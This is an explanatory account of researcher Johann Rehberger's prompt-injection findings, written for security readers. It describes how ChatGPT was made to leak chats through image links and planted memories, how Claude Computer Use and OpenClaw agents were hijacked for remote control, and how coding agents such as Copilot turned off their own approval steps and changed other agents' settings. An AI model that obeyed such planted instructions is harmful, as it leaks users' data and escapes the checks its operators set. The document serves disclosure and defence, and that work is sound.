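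OpenAI partly fixed the leak in December 2023, more than eight months after Rehberger reported it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT website began checking with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying it. Rehberger welcomed the change, but he could still slowly extract small amounts of text, and he couldn't tell what criteria the check used. The iPhone app lacked the check because OpenAI had built it into the website and would have to add it to each app separately. Rehberger suggested running it on the server, which would protect every version at once. The missing protection later mattered in his research on ChatGPT's memory.

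By April 2025 Rehberger was praising how OpenAI had changed. The company was now "very receptive" to reports, he told Strike Graph, and many bug bounty programmes had begun to list prompt injection as a type of vulnerability. He still objected to OpenAI's secrecy about how its defences worked.

OpenAI has since addressed part of that complaint. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) publicly explained the danger of web addresses that carry private data and the safeguards the company had built. Rehberger reviewed the accompanying paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He suggested further restrictions and warned that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about the safeguard and leave it out of new features, a risk the iPhone app had already illustrated.

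In March 2026, almost three years after Rehberger's first report, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme that explicitly accepts prompt injection and data exfiltration in its agents. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to verify, but it could exclude serious flaws. An attacker who plants instructions where thousands of people's agents will read them can do a lot of harm with a much lower success rate. Neither bounty announcement mentions the reports that OpenAI turned down in 2023.

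### What carried over from his earlier work

Rehberger kept much of his method when he moved to language models. He still drew data flows, looked for places where untrusted text entered a system, and checked what each part had permission to do. He explained the plugin attack using the confused deputy, an idea much older than ChatGPT. His technical study in 2020 seems to have mattered less directly. He had no access to ChatGPT's weights, and his 2023 findings came from watching how the product handled web pages, images and plugins. They depended more on his experience with web applications than on knowing how to train a neural network.

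His comparison with SQL injection holds only up to a point. In both cases, a system mistakes an outsider's text for a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this in a database by sending the command and the outsider's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. Training can teach a model to give some parts priority, but it can't guarantee the result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that it may be more useful to treat language models as something new that people "don't yet fully understand".

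Rehberger came to a similar view, telling Strike Graph in 2025 that he did not think anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection against a determined attacker. He said that tricking a model might have more in common with social engineering, the manipulation of people. Fixing a SQL injection flaw removes the attacker's ability to give commands, whereas Zapier's confirmation step and OpenAI's link check only limit what happens after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing connections. *OpenAI Help*, quoted in Willison (2026), states that the setting is meant to block the final stage of data theft but does not keep malicious instructions out of the material that ChatGPT reads.

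## What has his AI research shown, and what does he conclude from it?

Rehberger's 2023 attacks on ChatGPT affected one conversation at a time. From 2024 he concentrated on products that keep information between conversations or act on a user's computer, where one malicious web page can do more damage, for longer.

### Planted memories in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT, which stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. Rehberger had been waiting for it because he wanted to see how OpenAI would protect it. He told Strike Graph that he was driving when he heard of the release and stopped at a coffee shop to try it. One of the first false memories he planted was that he was 102 years old.

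He reported the problem in May 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a stronger demonstration. It planted a memory containing an instruction to leak every message through an image address, the method he had reported in 2023. It worked in ChatGPT's new Mac app, which lacked the link check OpenAI had added to the website. Once a user opened a malicious page or document with ChatGPT, everything they typed and every reply went to Rehberger's server, in that conversation and all later ones.

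OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, and Rehberger published the attack that month. The fix stopped the leak, but web pages and documents could still plant memories. He advised users to check their stored memories and delete any they did not recognise.

The attack had limits, since a planted memory affected only one user, who first had to open the attacker's content. The headline of TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* added that it "might not be as bad as it sounds". But half of the problem remained unrepaired, and at the Black Hat Europe security conference later that year, Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a website that the link check allowed. This gave him a *command and control* system, which intruders use to keep sending orders to compromised machines. Other researchers have since exploited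 the memory too. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak data before it answered any question.

### Why he used security terms

Rehberger disliked the label "model safety" for flaws like this one. He told Strike Graph that if an attack can steal a user's data, it is a security problem, whatever anyone calls it. In his experience, people discussing AI safety tended to talk about probabilities, and he wanted them to consider what an attacker could do to the whole application. The label can also affect how a company handles a report. OpenAI closed his report about false memories, and fixed the leak only after he showed stolen conversations arriving at his server.

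In *Trust No AI*, published in December 2024, Rehberger therefore sorted prompt injection by the CIA triad.

**Confidentiality.** In February 2024, a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

**Integrity.** Instructions hidden in a Google Docs file could make Google's AI feature replace a summary with a scam message urging the reader to call a phone number. Rehberger reported this in June 2023, and Google had not resolved it when the paper appeared.

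**Availability.** An email could stop an assistant from summarising it. Rehberger made Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system, report that it was "currently unavailable". When he later used Google's Gemini on the same inbox, it reported that Apple Intelligence was unavailable.

The triad suits managers who already know how to compare a data leak with an outage. The integrity category fits less well, because Rehberger also included a model's paraphrases and invented facts in it. Those can mislead people, but they occur without an attacker and leave the original document unchanged.

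The paper's most persuasive evidence is a list of eleven products, from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, in which he had found and reported the image leak. So many separate teams probably wouldn't have made the same mistake if it had been obvious.

### Computer-use agents and the Month of AI Bugs

In October 2024 Rehberger tested Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets the Claude model operate a computer. When Claude visited a web page he had prepared, it downloaded and ran a program that gave him remote control of the machine. He called such hijacked agents "ZombAIs". According to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides he presented at the Chaos Computer Club's congress, Anthropic closed his report without fixing the problem because its documentation already warned of the risk.

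OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, had more protections, including screens for the user to confirm an action. Rehberger still got it to copy a user's private email address into a website he controlled. OpenAI fixed this within weeks, but Rehberger wrote in *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* (2026) that he did not know exactly what the company had changed.

In August 2025 he published a flaw almost every day, mostly in coding agents, which write and run software for developers. He called the project the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts that name 15 products, among them ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Windsurf and Google's Jules. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that vendors had fixed "many" of the flaws, but some had not responded. Post titles and his later slides confirm six repairs in four products (Amp Code, Claude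 Code, Amazon Q Developer and GitHub Copilot), and the full number is probably higher.

The congress slides give dates for some of the responses:

| Product | Effect of the flaw | Reported | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Leaked private data through internet address lookups | 26 May 2025 | Fixed by 6 June 2025 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Ran an attacker's commands on the developer's computer | 5 July 2025 | Fixed on 17 July; public advisory on 7 October |
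| GitHub Copilot | Ran an attacker's code on the developer's computer | Not given | Fixed on 12 August 2025 |
| Google's Gemini models | Followed instructions in characters that people cannot see | February 2024 | Not addressed in the models by December 2025 |

Rehberger found that several coding agents could edit their own settings without asking the developer. Copilot normally asked before it ran a command, but instructions hidden in a project's files could make it change its settings to turn that approval step off. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, also reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft. Copilot and Claude Code could also change each other's settings, a related problem that is harder to fix. Rehberger complained that vendors typically care only about their own agent.

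For the last post, he built AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that used flaws in several coding agents to copy itself from one software project to another. He added an approval step so that it could spread only under his control.

He brought these results together in a talk at the congress in December 2025, and a paper with the same title followed in February. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) attributes the flaws to shared design failures, such as relying on a model's output as a security control, and reports that vendors' responses ranged from rapid fixes to none.

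### Agents under remote control

In March 2026 Rehberger returned to remote control with a system described in Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*. Its main target was OpenClaw, a personal agent that can handle email and start tasks on a schedule. He hijacked OpenClaw with a malicious email, without any action by its user. He hijacked two similar agents, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, through a document and a web page. The agents then regularly checked his server for new tasks.

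Rehberger could tell a hijacked agent in plain English what he wanted, such as a report on the machine it was running on, and the agent worked out the steps. An intruder who controls an ordinary computer has to send it exact commands. Rehberger expects hijacked agents to reduce the skill that attackers need.

His control was unreliable, however. One OpenClaw agent identified the planted instructions when it later summarised its notes for the day. Another stopped following them after a while, and some agents carried out only part of a task. He gave no success rates, so the experiment shows that such control is possible but not how often it would work. He did not release the tool.

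He presented related attacks that month at the conference [un]prompted. In the abstract of [un]prompted's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), he complains that new AI systems keep reintroducing known kinds of flaw, even where simple fixes exist. He was due to make the same criticism in May, in a webinar hosted by the security company Wiz.

### Will anyone solve prompt injection?

Rehberger's prediction that nobody will fully solve prompt injection has held up so far. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel gave the usual reason, that models cannot reliably tell instructions from outside text.

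Independent tests of coding agents have produced similar results. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an automated test with 314 attacks, covering 70 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. The researchers planted malicious instructions in files of coding rules, gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks, and recorded which commands the assistants ran. They found the weakness across tools, models and programming languages, and concluded that it was a fundamental flaw in the design of such assistants.

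Rehberger was less convincing when he told Strike Graph that better models follow all instructions better, "including attacker instructions". His own experiments a year later indicate that newer models can become harder to fool as well as more obedient. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was better at catching his attacks, though he found reliable ways around it after some testing. NanoClaw was very easy to hijack because it fell back on a much older Claude model by default.

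That progress helps most against an attacker who tries only once. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 emails would succeed is about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker can learn from failures. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) includes a test in which one AI agent keeps rewriting an email, using feedback on each attempt, until an email assistant sends the intended reply.

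### Limiting what an agent can do

Rehberger does not expect models to resist every attack, so he extends his 2023 advice on untrusted output to agents. Developers have to decide which tools an agent may use, under what conditions and with whose permissions. He favours *least privilege*, the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. He runs OpenClaw on a separate computer, without full administrative rights and with its own accounts and inboxes, so that a mistake cannot destroy his email.

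Vendors already use some of these limits. Anthropic advised running Computer Use in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment that contains the damage. That advice is a reasonable defence of its decision to close Rehberger's report, because no warning or filter could have guaranteed that the model would ignore a malicious page. Rehberger objected that it left customers to protect themselves. He preferred OpenAI's approach with Operator, where the company tried to enforce a security boundary that researchers could test.

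Sandboxes and confirmation screens also have weaknesses. Rehberger noted that a sandboxed agent can still pass on malicious text, for example when one agent summarises an email for another. Fogel described agents that had produced output that changed the limits of their own sandbox, much as Copilot could change its settings. He also warned that lists of pre-approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

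A more systematic defence starts from Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect secrets and send them away. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of the three unless a person approves its actions. For instance, an online shop's support agent could read customers' messages and order histories, but would need a person's approval before sending anything out.

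The rule makes an email assistant less convenient, since people want it to read messages, look things up and reply. Fogel considered the rule helpful but incomplete, and pointed to research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties. One possible reason, based on Rehberger's triad, is that the trifecta describes theft, which is a loss of confidentiality, but an attacker who wants to suppress a summary or insert a false phone number does not need to get any data out.

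So Rehberger also wants companies to log prompts, watch for changes to an agent's settings and be able to switch the agent off immediately. Fogel likewise called for monitoring as fast as the agents and credentials that expire quickly.

**The malicious insider.** Rehberger took the idea of an AI "drop-in remote worker" from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Such a worker would get a computer, read the company's documents and start on its tasks like a new employee. Rehberger told Strike Graph that a security engineer would see it as a potential malicious insider. Companies already have some experience containing dishonest employees, but an agent can act much faster and on a larger scale.

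The comparison is useful for deciding what an agent may access. It is less accurate about motive, because a hijacked agent is like an employee tricked by a stranger. It also leaves out ordinary carelessness. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. Limiting the agent's access would have helped in these cases, but looking only for malicious instructions would not. The researchers recommended keeping credentials for live systems where agents cannot access them, and found that a specific warning about the hazard reduced harm for all five models they tested.

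### Should vendors explain their defences?

Rehberger wants AI companies to disclose how they protect their products. When OpenAI issued a fix for his attack on Operator, he could not tell whether it addressed the underlying cause or only his specific example. He says vendors fear that such details would help attackers get around the defence, but he thinks it is good for more people to find weaknesses, because the vendor can then fix them sooner.

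His interviewer compared this with encryption, where experts came to trust published methods over secret ones. The comparison only partly works, because a published encryption method can stay secure as long as each user's key is secret, but a filter that recognises suspicious phrases may have nothing secret left once attackers know the phrases. The vendors' argument for secrecy is therefore stronger for filters than for fixed rules about which websites an agent may contact or which actions need approval. OpenAI's 2026 publication on links that carry private data fits this distinction, because it explained a safeguard based on fixed rules.

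### Carelessness and real attacks

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to regard ignoring a safety rule as normal after doing so repeatedly without harm. People often apply it to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted by Willison, Rehberger argued that AI companies were doing the same by letting unreliable model output trigger important actions. Because most days pass without an attack, he argued, they become less careful or drop human oversight, and wrongly conclude that their systems are secure.

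Willison agreed, but pointed out that at the end of 2025 there was still no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and he wondered whether anyone would care without one. A company could reasonably reply that it has many risks to manage and should spend money on those that have already harmed it. A long run without attacks is also what one would see if the danger were exaggerated, which weakens Rehberger's argument.

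Demonstrations have multiplied. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which cites his work, traces a progression from two-stage attacks in 2023 to some with five stages. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that the chatbot Grok was still leaking users' data through a flaw its maker had known about since June. These cases support Rehberger's complaints about repeated mistakes and slow repairs, but all of them came from researchers.

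There is less evidence of criminal use. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a blog post, cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. The detected attempts may have failed or even been tests. Bernstein's *Promptware cross-agent C2 detection*, the documentation for a detector built into software that coordinates AI agents, mentions twelve cases "in the wild" recorded by Palo Alto Networks' research unit by March 2026. Both figures are second-hand, and neither measures losses. They suggest that attackers have begun to use the technique, as Rehberger expected, but do not yet show that it causes as much damage as ordinary phishing or stolen passwords.

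### His standing among practitioners

Vendors, including some whose products he criticised, have accepted much of his work as genuine security research. Anthropic rated the Claude Code flaw as high severity, and both it and the GitHub Copilot flaw are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft had him speak about prompt injection at its 2024 BlueHat conference, according to The BlueHat Podcast. Between August and December 2025 he presented his research on agents at six events, in Taiwan, Thailand, Portugal, the United States, Canada and Germany. CCC credits him as a contributor to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

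The memory attack brought him attention outside specialist circles. Ars Technica and The Hacker News (*Spyware via Memory Function*, 2024) covered it, and the security expert Bruce Schneier shared it with his readers in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024). Halfway through the Month of AI Bugs, Willison called the project "fantastic and horrifying" in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). Developers have also started to build on Rehberger's research. Bernstein's detector, for example, uses Agent Commander as its threat model.
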